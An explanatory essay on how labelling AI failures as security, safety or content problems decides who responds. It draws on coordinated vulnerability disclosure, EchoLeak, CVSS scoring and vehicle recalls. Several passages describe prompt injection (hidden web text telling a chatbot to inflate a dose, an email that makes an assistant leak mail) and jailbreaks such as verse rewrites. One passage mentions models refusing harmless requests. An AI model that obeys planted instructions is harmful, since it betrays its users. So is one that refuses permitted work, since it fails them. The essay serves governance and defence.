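# How labeling AI harms as security, safety or content problems decides who responds

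## What do "security", "safety" and "content" mean as names for an AI failure?

A chatbot may give dangerous advice, an image generator may make a fake nude of a real person, and a software agent may delete its owner's email. Responding to such AI failures mostly falls to institutions that developed to handle older problems. Computer security teams deal with break-ins and the weaknesses that make them possible. Product-safety regulators and liability courts deal with goods that hurt people. Moderation teams at online services, and the laws that govern those services, deal with words and pictures. Before any of them takes up an AI failure, somebody has to label it a security, safety or content problem.

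In an invented case, a father asks a pharmacy's chatbot how much children's paracetamol (acetaminophen) to give a child who weighs 12 kilograms. The chatbot answers 1,800 milligrams, when the right answer is about 180.

Somebody may have planted the figure. The chatbot looks up doses on the web, and a stranger could have put up a page with an instruction in invisible text telling any AI model that read it to multiply the dose by ten. In that case the pharmacy is the target of an attack. Its security staff and the firm that supplies the model are responsible for responding, possibly with help from a computer emergency response team (CERT), which receives reports of vulnerabilities or incidents and coordinates the response.

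Or perhaps nobody planted anything, and the pharmacy gave customers a language model without making it check its figures against a drug reference or warning anyone that its answers are sometimes guesses. That sounds like a product defect, meaning a fault in design, manufacture or warnings that makes a product unreasonably dangerous. Safety regulators handle product defects, and so do courts if the child is harmed.

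The failure can also be called a content problem, based on the sentence on the screen, whatever caused it. The sentence is false medical information, much like a bad health tip on a social network, and should be blocked or taken down, which is moderators' work.

The father sees the same number whichever explanation is true, and on the first day the pharmacy probably knows little more than he does. More than one explanation can also be true, because a better-designed chatbot would not have obeyed a stranger's web page.

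A flaw is any property of an AI system that can cause harm, before anyone has labeled it. To label a flaw *security* is to treat it as a vulnerability, a weakness that lets an attacker break the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data by reading something private, altering something or taking the system down. To label it *safety* is to treat it as a product fault that can hurt people without an attack. To label it *content* is to treat the output itself as the problem to deal with, whatever produced it.

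People often use "safety" to cover security and content problems too. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 counts malicious use of AI as a safety risk, and many online platforms call their moderation department "trust and safety". Someone who reports a "safety issue" could therefore mean any of the three.

### Sorting by intent

People usually distinguish security from safety by asking whether anyone intended harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as a system's capacity to avoid unintended harmful outcomes, and AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A security problem requires a valuable asset, an adversary who wants it, and a vulnerability that lets the adversary in.

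Intent matters even when the harm is the same, because an attacker can adapt to a defense, unlike random noise. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a line where noise may garble it. She attaches a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number that a public formula computes from the message. Bob runs the formula on whatever arrives, and if his number differs from *S*, he knows something went wrong. This works well against noise but not against Eve, who changes the message on purpose. The damage might be identical, but Eve also knows the formula and can attach a fresh checksum to her altered version. To detect her changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold.

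That is a good reason to care about intent, and the test classifies the wrong dose reasonably well once somebody knows the cause. Lin and colleagues list false medical advice that stems from gaps in training data as a safety matter, and a planted instruction would make it a security matter. They have no separate category for content, and they include moderation filters among their safety tools. They count toxic output as a safety failure when it comes from poor training and disinformation as a security failure when a user deliberately elicits it, so the same false paragraph could fall under either heading.

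### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the internet security specialist Eric Rescorla (2026) explains that writing a scam email is, for the model, much like writing any other email, so the model can already do it and the developer has to add the refusal. Developers do this by training the model to decline and by filtering its inputs and outputs. Both methods can fail, because a request can take any form and the model does not respond the same way every time. Rescorla cites an experiment by Bisconti and colleagues, who got a variety of models to comply by rewriting the forbidden request as verse.

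Under the intent test, a jailbreak is a security problem, because the user is an adversary who means to get around the developer's controls. Lin and colleagues classify jailbreaks this way, and so does Rescorla. But an ordinary break-in involves an outsider getting into a system or data belonging to someone else, whereas a jailbreaker is a customer using the text box the developer provided. The jailbreak typically produces only text, without leaking anyone's data or disrupting the service for other users.

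Lin and colleagues' definition of security requires both an intentional attack and a threat to confidentiality, integrity or availability. A jailbreak is clearly an intentional attack, but it meets the second requirement only if a developer's refusal policy counts as part of the system's integrity. One can argue that it does, because the developer built a control and the user defeated it. But by that reasoning, a teenager who talks a chatbot into swearing has also breached the system's integrity, and most security teams would not want to handle that case.

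If the text itself does the harm, knowing the user's intent is of limited use to a responder. Instructions for making a nerve agent are equally dangerous whether a model volunteers them or a user tricks it into providing them. This difficulty shows in Rescorla's classification, which lists "undesirable content" under both safety, where it covers models that spontaneously encourage self-harm, and security, where it covers users who seek forbidden material. The countermeasures also overlap, since retraining a model is a kind of redesign and filtering its output is a kind of moderation.

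Some people who jailbreak models are hardly adversaries. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, so users learn to push, for instance by pleading that they will lose their job. Rescorla calls the line between safety and security "somewhat blurry" in such cases, especially when the user doesn't know what limits the developer intended. A nurse who rephrases a question about lethal doses after a refusal may type the same words as a poisoner.

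A company's intent can be just as hard to judge. Rescorla notes that a firm that tunes a chatbot to keep people talking may not want to hurt them, but may still choose to ignore evidence of harm. That conduct is hard to classify with a test that allows only two answers, malicious or not malicious.

Prompt injection fits the security label better, because the attacker and the victim are different people. The attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. This can happen because the user's request and the document the user wants summarized reach the model as one stream of text, and the markers that separate them are not enough to stop the model from confusing the two. In 2025 a researcher found hidden instructions to write a favorable review in 18 papers on a preprint site, presumably aimed at reviewers who let an AI read the papers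 for them. In a more harmful version, a malicious email makes an AI assistant send the user's other mail to the attacker, which is a clear loss of confidentiality.

The planted dose is more like the fake review than the stolen mail. Nobody knows how to block prompt injection reliably, so one defense assumes that an injection will succeed and restricts what the model can then do, such as which files it can open or where it can send things. Rescorla points out that these limits can stop harmful actions but not a dishonest review, where the output is all the attacker wants. They wouldn't stop a wrong dose from reaching a father either, so even when there is an obvious attacker, the security team's best available defense doesn't catch the harmful sentence.

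### What each label asks for

Intent also determines what information a responder needs, so the labels have practical effects. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a common framework for reporting AI incidents. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site that gives its writers' own views and not the organization's, argues that the framework lacks details that security teams need, and that security forms would suit most other incidents badly.

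Its example is a camera that fails to recognize people with certain facial features as human. If the camera simply misclassifies those people, the report should describe the harm to them. But if burglars learn to alter their faces so that a home security camera misses them, a responder has to know how easy the trick is, how many people know it, how common the camera is, and whether other products share its parts. The framework has no fields for this information, which the responder needs to decide whether to publish. It makes sense to warn everyone if attackers already know the trick, but if hardly anyone knows it, there is more reason to stay silent until a fix is ready.

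Requiring everyone to use the security form is no better. Someone reporting a robot injury or a human rights violation has no attack to document, and a form that requires one may obscure the facts that matter. The OECD post compares this to food poisoning, where a lettuce leaf can kill someone even though nobody attacked the food supply. The post proposes either adding a security extension to the common form or running a parallel process, with a clear way to move a case from one to the other when an apparent accident reveals a vulnerability.

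This is persuasive about forms, but the post sorts its own examples by intent and has the same problem with content. It puts an Alexa speaker that recommended a dangerous challenge to a ten-year-old under accidents. It puts antisemitic image results for a search about baby strollers, allegedly the product of a hate campaign, under security. In both cases the harm came from what a machine presented to a person, and a moderator might well want to handle them the same way.

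The form is only part of it. A label settles four things: who must act, who must be told and how soon, which legal tool applies, and what counts as a fix. In rough outline, and in the form each route takes for ordinary software, goods and posts:

| | Security | Safety | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The vendor's security team, sometimes with a CERT | The maker, under a regulator or a court | The service's moderation team |
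| Who must be told, and how soon | The vendor first, in private; the public after a fix or a deadline | The regulator and the owners, soon after the maker learns of the danger | The service, through a complaint; any deadline is usually for removal |
| Which legal tool applies | Computer-crime and breach-notification law | Recall powers and product liability | Laws on illegal content, and platform immunity (protection from liability for what users publish) |
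| What counts as a fix | A patch, or limits on the damage | Repair, replacement, refund, redesign or a warning | Removing or restricting the item |

Under vulnerability disclosure, the pharmacy would keep quiet while engineers worked on the problem, and other parents would go on asking about doses. In a recall, it would warn those parents immediately. Moderation might block the one bad answer, but that wouldn't help a parent who asked about ibuprofen.

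The table hardly covers the father. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) proposes judging any instrument of AI governance by four questions: who is affected, what harm it tracks, where a person can complain, and who has authority to correct the harm. An injured family can take a product liability claim to court, and a moderation system usually has a complaint button. The security route offers the father less, because breach-notification law mostly covers exposed personal data and he lost none.

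### Who owns the problem

Long before chatbots, sociologists noticed that the name of a problem tends to be linked to who is in charge of it. Joseph Gusfield studied drunk driving in the United States in *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981). According to a review in La Vie des idées (2009), Gusfield starts from the idea that no public problem exists by itself and that people construct it collectively out of events. Some groups come to "own" the problem, meaning that their account of it becomes the public one. Spinelli (2023), in *Interest in disinterestedness in the epidemiology of health systems and services*, writes that a group becomes an owner by having answers to three questions: how such a thing is possible, what to do about it, and who does it.

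In Gusfield's own example, a fatal crash may involve a drunk driver, a car that protects its occupants poorly, an unlit road, and a bar with a large parking lot and no bus stop. In *Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research*, Moore (2017) recounts Gusfield's argument that research and policy focused on the "killer drunk", and so on the individual motorist instead of institutions or physical surroundings. The remedies were therefore police, courts and punishment.

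Gusfield also separates causal responsibility (what brought the trouble about) from political responsibility (who has to do something about it). This distinction is useful for AI because a stranger who planted the wrong dose would have caused the trouble, but nobody would expect the stranger to repair the chatbot.

*Redefining Risks and Redistributing Responsibilities*, a study of car safety, is closer to the product label. Some advocates wanted technology to compensate for irresponsible drivers, and other organizations resisted because it would have shifted duties onto them or their allies. The study argues that whoever controlled the exact definition of the risk had an advantage in deciding both the solution and who had to carry it out. Still, these interpretive histories of road safety show only that particular definitions accompanied particular remedies, not that the definitions came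 first. The car study also describes a fight, so a group can evidently lose ownership of a problem.

The claim to test is that a label both describes an AI failure and determines which institution responds to it. *One Health in the public mind* makes a milder claim about public policy in general, that the definition of a problem shapes which solutions people consider legitimate or feasible. Few people would dispute that. The stronger claim could be false. Institutions might step in first and choose a name afterward, several might respond at once under different names, or the same institution might respond because of the facts, whatever the failure was called. In the father's case, it would count against the claim if the pharmacy reported an attack and a product regulator still opened a file on the chatbot.

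## What happens when an AI failure is reported as a security vulnerability?

On November 2, 1988, Cornell graduate student Robert Tappan Morris released a worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet. It spread far more aggressively than he had intended, and thousands of computers slowed to a halt. Administrators who had worked out how to stop the worm struggled to tell others, partly because many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves. Within weeks DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) as a central place to call. The university describes it as the world's first computer security incident response team.

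The center began with an emergency, but much of its later work concerned flaws that nobody had exploited yet. If a researcher reports such a flaw only to the vendor, the vendor may leave it unfixed for years, but if she publishes it immediately, attackers learn of it at the same time as their potential victims. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is a compromise in which she tells the vendor privately first and publishes after a fix or a deadline.

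### From private report to public advisory

EchoLeak went through the whole process in 2025. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. Goldman (2025) reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that an attacker could access private information in a user's emails, spreadsheets and chats just by sending the user an email. The user didn't have to click on anything.

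Aim Security, a startup, found EchoLeak in January and privately reported it to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles such reports for all of Microsoft's products. The vendor's engineers then triage the report, which means they try to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and work out whose code has to change. OpenAI (2025), for instance, aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, after which its security team investigates. Triage of EchoLeak was slow. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that the flaw was so new that Microsoft needed time to involve the right teams and educate them.

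Triage usually produces a severity score from 0 to 10, under a public formula called the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In its simplest form, version 3.1 of the formula adds a number for how easy the attack is to a number for how much damage it does. EchoLeak got 3.9 for ease, the maximum, because the attacker needed no account and no help from the victim. The damage number is

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

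where *C*, *I* and *A* stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is worth 0.56 if the loss is high, 0.22 if it is low and 0 if there is none.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public copy of the flaw's record, contains two severity scores. The US National Vulnerability Database counted only a high loss of confidentiality, which gives an impact of 3.6 and a total of 7.5. Microsoft also counted a low loss of integrity and judged that the damage reached beyond the vulnerable component, which slightly changes the impact formula and adds a multiplier of 1.08. Microsoft's total is 9.3, or "critical".

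The scorers disagreed about EchoLeak, but the formula had terms for what it did, whereas it has none for a child getting too much medicine. If nobody planted the pharmacy chatbot's wrong dose, the error leaks no data, alters none and takes nothing down. *C*, *I* and *A* are then all zero, so the score is zero no matter how many parents follow the advice. Version 4.0 of the scoring system, released in 2023, has optional fields for human safety.

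During an embargo, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret while the vendor works on a fix. CERT/CC normally ends the embargo 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, whether or not a fix exists, but it can change the date, for example if attackers are already using the flaw. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the vendor releases a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days before it publishes the details. The 90-day limit is still in use, and the team's *Reporting Transparency* page lists flaws reported to Apple on October 30, 2026, with deadlines of January 28, 2027.

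Keeping the details private at first protects users, because an attacker who reads them can often strike before users have installed a fix. The details are published later because a vendor with no deadline has little reason to hurry, and because customers and other developers need to know what went wrong. Aim waited longer than either deadline would have required. Microsoft tried a fix in April and found more problems in May, and Aim didn't publish until June, about five months after finding the flaw. Gruss called that "on the (very) high side".

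The flaw also needs an identifier, so that people know they are discussing the same one. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program authorizes vendors and other bodies to assign these identifiers. Microsoft reserved CVE-2025-32711 on April 9 and published the record on June 11, the day Aim publicly disclosed the flaw. The last step is an advisory, which tells customers what to do. In this case, they didn't need to do anything because Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers. The company said the flaw hadn't affected any customers.

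Security advisories that require no action from customers are fairly new. Microsoft Security Response Center's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) explains that cloud companies used to keep quiet about flaws they had fixed themselves. It announces that Microsoft will now issue CVEs for critical ones even when customers don't need to act, so that others can learn from them. OpenAI, by contrast, generally assigns CVEs only to flaws in software it distributes, not to problems on its servers, so a flaw like EchoLeak in ChatGPT might well not get one. This matters particularly for AI failures because so many of them happen on the developer's servers.

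### One vendor, one bug, one patch

EchoLeak suited this process well because the flaw had to be kept secret from attackers, and one company ran the service and could change it for every customer at once. The process assumes that a flaw belongs to one vendor, that an engineer can reproduce it, and that a patch will fix it. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) argues that established disclosure practice and AI security are growing apart. These assumptions are a large part of the reason.

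Ordinary technology can have similar problems. Spectre, a family of processor flaws that became public in 2018, affected chips from several makers, and the remedies reduced the risk without removing it. The industry coped, with difficulty. Spectre was exceptional, but many of these problems are normal for language models.

Reproducing a flaw is harder because, as Rescorla points out, many models give different answers to the same input. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives the tenfold dose in one in 200 replies. An engineer who asks the question 50 times has a 78% chance of seeing only correct answers (0.995^50 ≈ 0.78), and may reasonably close the report. She would need about 600 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. After the repair, 600 correct answers in a row would show only that the error rate is probably below one in 200.

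Cattell and Ghosh (2024) argue that reports about machine learning models have to meet thresholds of statistical validity. A screenshot of one bad answer shows that the model can produce it, but the developer also needs to know how often it does. This requirement is a nuisance more than a fundamental obstacle. Reports take more work to write and check, and calling a problem "fixed" becomes a claim about how often it occurs.

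The lack of a complete patch is more serious. EchoLeak was a form of prompt injection, which nobody can yet block reliably, and Gruss thought the long-term fix was to fundamentally redesign AI agents. Microsoft has since published at least one more Copilot flaw that could disclose information, though it may have had a different cause. Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* describes this flaw, too, as needing no action from customers.

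An embargo makes sense if it ends with a fix, because publishing the attack then does little harm. If the developer can only make an attack succeed less often, publishing on day 90 gives everyone an attack that still sometimes works. But waiting for a complete fix could mean never publishing, which deadlines were supposed to prevent. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, even a good fix may not help much, because the developer can't update the copies people already have.

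The wrong dose involves both a pharmacy and the firm that supplies its model, rather than a single vendor, and the same model may run inside hundreds of other products. It's also unclear whether the model is the right thing to report. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, argues that CVEs should usually be assigned to the frameworks and applications that load a model. EchoLeak fits that view, since its record names Copilot and not the language model inside it. But some flaws appear in different companies' models, and no single application is to blame for those.

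### CERT/CC's AI cases

The Software Engineering Institute decided in the summer of 2023 that AI needed its own responders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. The resulting team, AISIRT, works alongside the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which publishes notes on the reports it handles, including those about AI. Its notes from early 2025 include two cases that a security team would recognize as ordinary software flaws. In one, prompt injection in PandasAI, a tool for asking questions of data in plain language, could let an attacker run code of their choice. The other involves weaknesses in PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models.

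In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published a more unusual note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. Either jailbreak could get a model to produce forbidden material, such as instructions about weapons or drugs, and one worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, but was more concerned that almost the same wording worked on so many services.

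In this case, the center passed one warning to many organizations, as DARPA had wanted it to do in 1988. It notified five developers on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, and published on April 25. The first five had 50 days before publication, slightly more than the standard 45, while X had 17.

Six of the seven companies on the CERT/CC note's status list have no statement beside their names, although CERT/CC also wrote that various vendors had sent statements and changed their services. The seventh, DeepSeek, called the finding a "traditional jailbreak attack", not an architectural vulnerability, and promised to keep improving its protections. Its status for the first jailbreak is "Not Affected", but the note also lists it among the services where that jailbreak worked.

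A company that didn't respond publicly may still have acted, but a reader of the note can't tell who fixed what, and there is no CVE number to help them follow up. Reporting the jailbreaks as vulnerabilities got the right companies notified within weeks, which one researcher writing to one company wouldn't have managed. It was much less effective at getting a public answer from them.

Security teams are also short of time. AI tools now find flaws in ordinary software at a high rate, and more than 700 people registered for a forum the CVE Program (2026) held on the subject in July. Participants complained of duplicate reports, false alarms and invented details. Daniel Larson of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, described flaws found in abandoned projects where it was unclear who should assign a CVE. Security teams would have to handle a report about a chatbot's bad advice alongside all of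 these.

### What the law requires, and how fast

Researchers follow CVD mostly by custom, but labeling an AI failure a security problem can also create a legal duty to report it. Three sets of rules matter most for companies in Europe and the United States.

| | Who reports, and to whom | What starts the clock | How long they have |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (reporting duties since September 11, 2026) | Makers of hardware and software products, to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in the product, or that a severe incident has affected its security | 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller notice; a final report 14 days after a fix is available or, for an incident, a month after the fuller notice |
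| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA, 2022) | Operators of critical infrastructure, to CISA | Reasonably believing that a substantial cyber incident has occurred, or paying a ransom | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a ransom payment |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule of 2023 | Listed companies, in a public filing | Deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors | Four business days |

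Operators don't have to file either CIRCIA report with CISA until a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final version, and moved its target to May 2026.

These deadlines are much shorter than an embargo, but they mostly don't conflict with it. A warning under the Cyber Resilience Act goes to the authorities, who can keep the details confidential. An SEC filing is public, but the company may leave out technical details that would hinder its response.

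All three rules cover attacks and intrusions, and a vulnerability alone doesn't require a report. EchoLeak, with no known exploitation, wouldn't have triggered the European reporting deadline even if the duty had existed in 2025. A wrong dose that the chatbot produced by itself wouldn't have triggered it either. The planted dose comes closer to qualifying, because somebody tampered with what the chatbot read. But the Cyber Resilience Act mostly excludes standalone web services, and a pharmacy chain could decide that one bad answer isn't material to its investors. Laws written for AI incidents require reports on other grounds, including harm to people.

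### Proposals for a wider process

In *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2021), CERT/CC researchers asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning got CVE numbers. By 2024 there were two different ideas about failures that don't fit the security process.

In *Building Trust*, a paper from the software company Red Hat, Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024) proposed "distinct yet parallel structures" for handling security vulnerabilities and safety hazards, under one overall risk program. They argued that a vulnerability is static because it exists from the moment somebody writes it into the software, whereas a hazard can change as society's expectations do. Judging hazards would also require different people, such as ethicists and policymakers.

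This works for a model whose jokes become offensive over time, but not for the wrong dose, which was ten times too high when the chatbot launched and will stay wrong by the same amount. Sidhpurwala and colleagues also acknowledge that one prompt injection can cause both kinds of problem, so someone would still have to decide which team gets the report.

Cattell and Ghosh preferred to widen the existing process. Their "Coordinated Flaw Disclosure" would keep the practices of CVD but also accept reports of problems, such as bias, that don't meet the definition of a vulnerability. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach in much more detail. Its 34 authors include security specialists, lawyers and machine learning researchers. The paper makes three proposals.

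The first is a standard flaw report, which Longpre and Appel describe in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. It would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and list the policies the flaw violates. If the flaw is in a model's output, the reporter should add how often the bad output appears. Someone reporting the wrong dose could fill in this form without knowing whether anyone had planted the error.

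The second proposal is that developers run disclosure programs with a broad scope and a safe harbor for researchers. Companies that pay rewards for flaws in their AI systems often restrict the rewards to security flaws, and Longpre and Appel want these companies to consider safety and trustworthiness as well. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) gives a good reason to do so. It found that vendors and researchers concentrate on technical vulnerabilities, while most actual incidents involve content safety.

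The safe harbor is meant to protect researchers from legal action by the companies they test. Terms of service may forbid "automatic data collection", but a researcher who wants to show that an error appears once in 200 answers has to collect hundreds of answers. Under the proposal, the company publishes rules for testers and commits to taking no legal action unless there is evidence that someone broke them. This promise binds only the company, so it can't stop a prosecutor or make it legal to generate images of child abuse to test a filter.

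The third proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center for flaws that several developers share. It would send each report to everyone who might have to act, including data suppliers, model developers, hosting sites, app makers and government agencies, and would tell the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the length of the delay and handle requests to extend it. CERT/CC did roughly this with the two jailbreaks, but the center would cover a much wider range of flaws.

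In 2026 a group from universities, companies and nonprofits launched FLARE-AI, a website where anyone can report an AI flaw and choose who should receive the report. One possible recipient is CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC and AISIRT will review the reports sent to them and, "if warranted", arrange disclosure with the affected companies and issue CVE numbers.

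Reporters therefore don't have to choose a label on the form, but the people who read their reports may still have to. CERT/CC's tools are CVE numbers and vulnerability notes, so it's hard to see what it would do about a chatbot that encourages a depressed teenager, beyond forwarding the report. FLARE-AI can also send reports to incident databases and developers, but developers still decide whether to act on reports that aren't about security.

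### When secrecy leaves people exposed

Secrecy is the part of coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) least suited to other kinds of failure. If an AI system gives parents the wrong dose of a medicine and no attacker caused the error, an embargo only keeps the information from the parents, who might have checked the bottle if someone had warned them.

Even for ordinary software flaws, the case for a long embargo is weaker than it was. A discussion on Openwall's security mailing list (2026) considered whether AI services make secrets harder to keep. One contributor worried that the services train on their users' conversations, so that a flaw found by one researcher could surface for the next. The contributor didn't know whether or how quickly this might happen, but was tempted to treat anything found with a language model as "trivially discoverable". More simply, two people using the same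 tool can find the same flaw. Ken Williams of Broadcom told the CVE forum that companies may find a flaw themselves and then receive reports of it from outsiders months later. A wrong dose given by an AI model is even easier to rediscover, because a parent can come across it just by asking what dose to give.

Secrecy is still useful for some failures that people wouldn't normally call attacks. For example, an image generator might make fake nudes of real people when a user phrases a request in a certain way. The public needs to know about the danger because people are already being harmed, but publishing the exact wording would help more users make these images.

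Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced that it has reported a flaw within about a week of doing so, naming the company, the product and the deadline but keeping the technical details back. It made the change because a fix often goes first to another company that builds the faulty part into its own product, and users stay exposed until that company passes the fix on (Willis, 2025). AI has the same kind of supply chain, so a model developer can correct an error long before every pharmacy using the model has switched to the corrected version.

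A notice like that would still be of little use to the father. Project Zero's entries have descriptions such as "macOS Frameworks", from which other engineers can learn that something is coming but an ordinary person can't learn what to avoid. Before the cause was fully understood, someone would need to tell him that the chatbot sometimes gets children's doses wrong and that he should check the label.

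## What happens when an AI failure is treated as a product defect to be recalled?

Until the 1960s, American road-safety campaigns mostly urged drivers to slow down, stay sober and pay attention, and largely took the design of cars for granted. Ralph Nader attacked this view in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), arguing that car makers knew how to build cars that injured fewer people and chose not to. Safety researchers made a related point about the "second collision", when the driver hits the steering column after the car hits, say, a tree. The driver's carelessness may explain the first collision, but the engineer's design of the column affects how badly the driver is hurt in the second.

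The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which became law in September 1966, let the federal government set safety standards for new cars and required makers to tell owners about safety defects. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now enforces it. At first, makers could still charge owners for the repair, even when the defect might cause the brakes to fail. In 1974, Congress required makers to repair defects for free.

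In 1966, car crashes gained a second owner, in Gusfield's sense. Police kept arresting drunk drivers, but one crash could now lead to both a prosecution and a recall. This fits poorly with the idea that each problem has one label and one matching institution.

### From a defect to a completion report

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, a maker must start a recall if it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect affects safety. NHTSA can also order a recall after it investigates, publishes an initial finding, and hears from the maker and other interested parties. Makers nearly always start a recall before NHTSA orders one, though often with an NHTSA investigation already open.

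The maker then has five working days to report to the agency, under NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020). The report covers the number of vehicles, the share likely to have the defect, the danger, the planned fix, and a dated history of how the company reached its decision.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, gives one such history in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On April 11 and 19, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on June 8, and NHTSA dates the company's first report June 12.

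Waymo met the reporting deadline even though 62 days had passed since the first incident, because the deadline runs from when the company decides there is a defect. Waymo used the time reasonably, restricting freeway driving after both sets of events, but a less careful company could do nothing. NHTSA can punish such delays, and in 2014 General Motors paid $35 million for reporting a deadly ignition-switch defect late.

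The U.S. Code's *Remedies for defects and noncompliance* lets the maker choose whether to repair the vehicle, replace it or refund its price, less depreciation. If the maker chooses repair but doesn't fix the vehicle adequately within a reasonable time, it has to replace the vehicle or give the refund. NHTSA can also hold a hearing on whether the maker has met its duties and order specific action.

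The maker has 60 days after reporting the defect to write to owners, whom it finds through state registration records. The letter describes the defect and the danger, and explains how to get the free fix. If the fix isn't ready, the maker sends a warning first and a second letter later. It then sends NHTSA eight quarterly reports and three annual ones, and the agency publishes the percentage of vehicles fixed.

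NHTSA follows this routine even when the product is software. In May 2026 Waymo reported that 3,791 of its driving systems might take a car into standing water on a fast road. The company had already restricted where the cars could go in bad weather but had no permanent fix. In its reply, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing one.

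Two other US agencies run similar systems: the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) for most household goods and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical devices.

| | Road vehicles | Consumer products | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | The maker or NHTSA decides that a defect affects safety | Information suggesting a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, or an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | A death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction that may involve the device; separately, a correction or removal to reduce a health risk |
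| Deadline for telling the regulator | 5 working days after the decision | 24 hours after getting the information; a company that is unsure can usually investigate for up to 10 working days first | 30 calendar days for an injury or malfunction, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection; 10 working days after starting a correction or removal |
| Who can force action | NHTSA, after hearing the maker and the public | CPSC, after a formal hearing | FDA, which can order a halt to distribution and use, and then a recall after offering a hearing |

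The consumer-product deadline is harder to put off because, after ten working days, CPSC presumes that a company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found. A company can be required to report even if nobody has been hurt, and the staff's advice is "when in doubt, report". But CPSC generally can't publish a company's report unless the company consents or the case reaches a settlement, a legal complaint or a formal health finding. NHTSA routinely publishes recall reports. If a pharmacy told a regulator about its chatbot's wrong dose within a day, but the regulator had to keep the report confidential, parents would be no better informed than under a security embargo.

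### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. Its software misclassified the crash as a side collision and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The day after the crash, Cruise employees played a video of it for regulators, relying on the footage to show the dragging instead of mentioning it themselves. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing that part. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

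California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Two weeks later, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to update their software so that they would stay in place after certain crashes instead of pulling over.

In 2024, Cruise paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA, plus a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. All three penalties were for what Cruise told officials or failed to tell them, not for the dragging itself. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

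The penalties were trivial for a company of Cruise's size, but regulators could punish the omission only because Cruise had a duty to give them an accurate account. A company that leaves details of a chatbot failure out of a blog post may embarrass itself, but it hasn't falsified a report to a safety regulator.

### Fixes that didn't hold

Waymo's cars have sometimes passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The company installed new software on all affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, 2025. On December 2, after the repair was complete, Waymo's Safety Board decided to conduct a recall, according to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is investigating the incidents, puts the number of recalled vehicles at 3,067.

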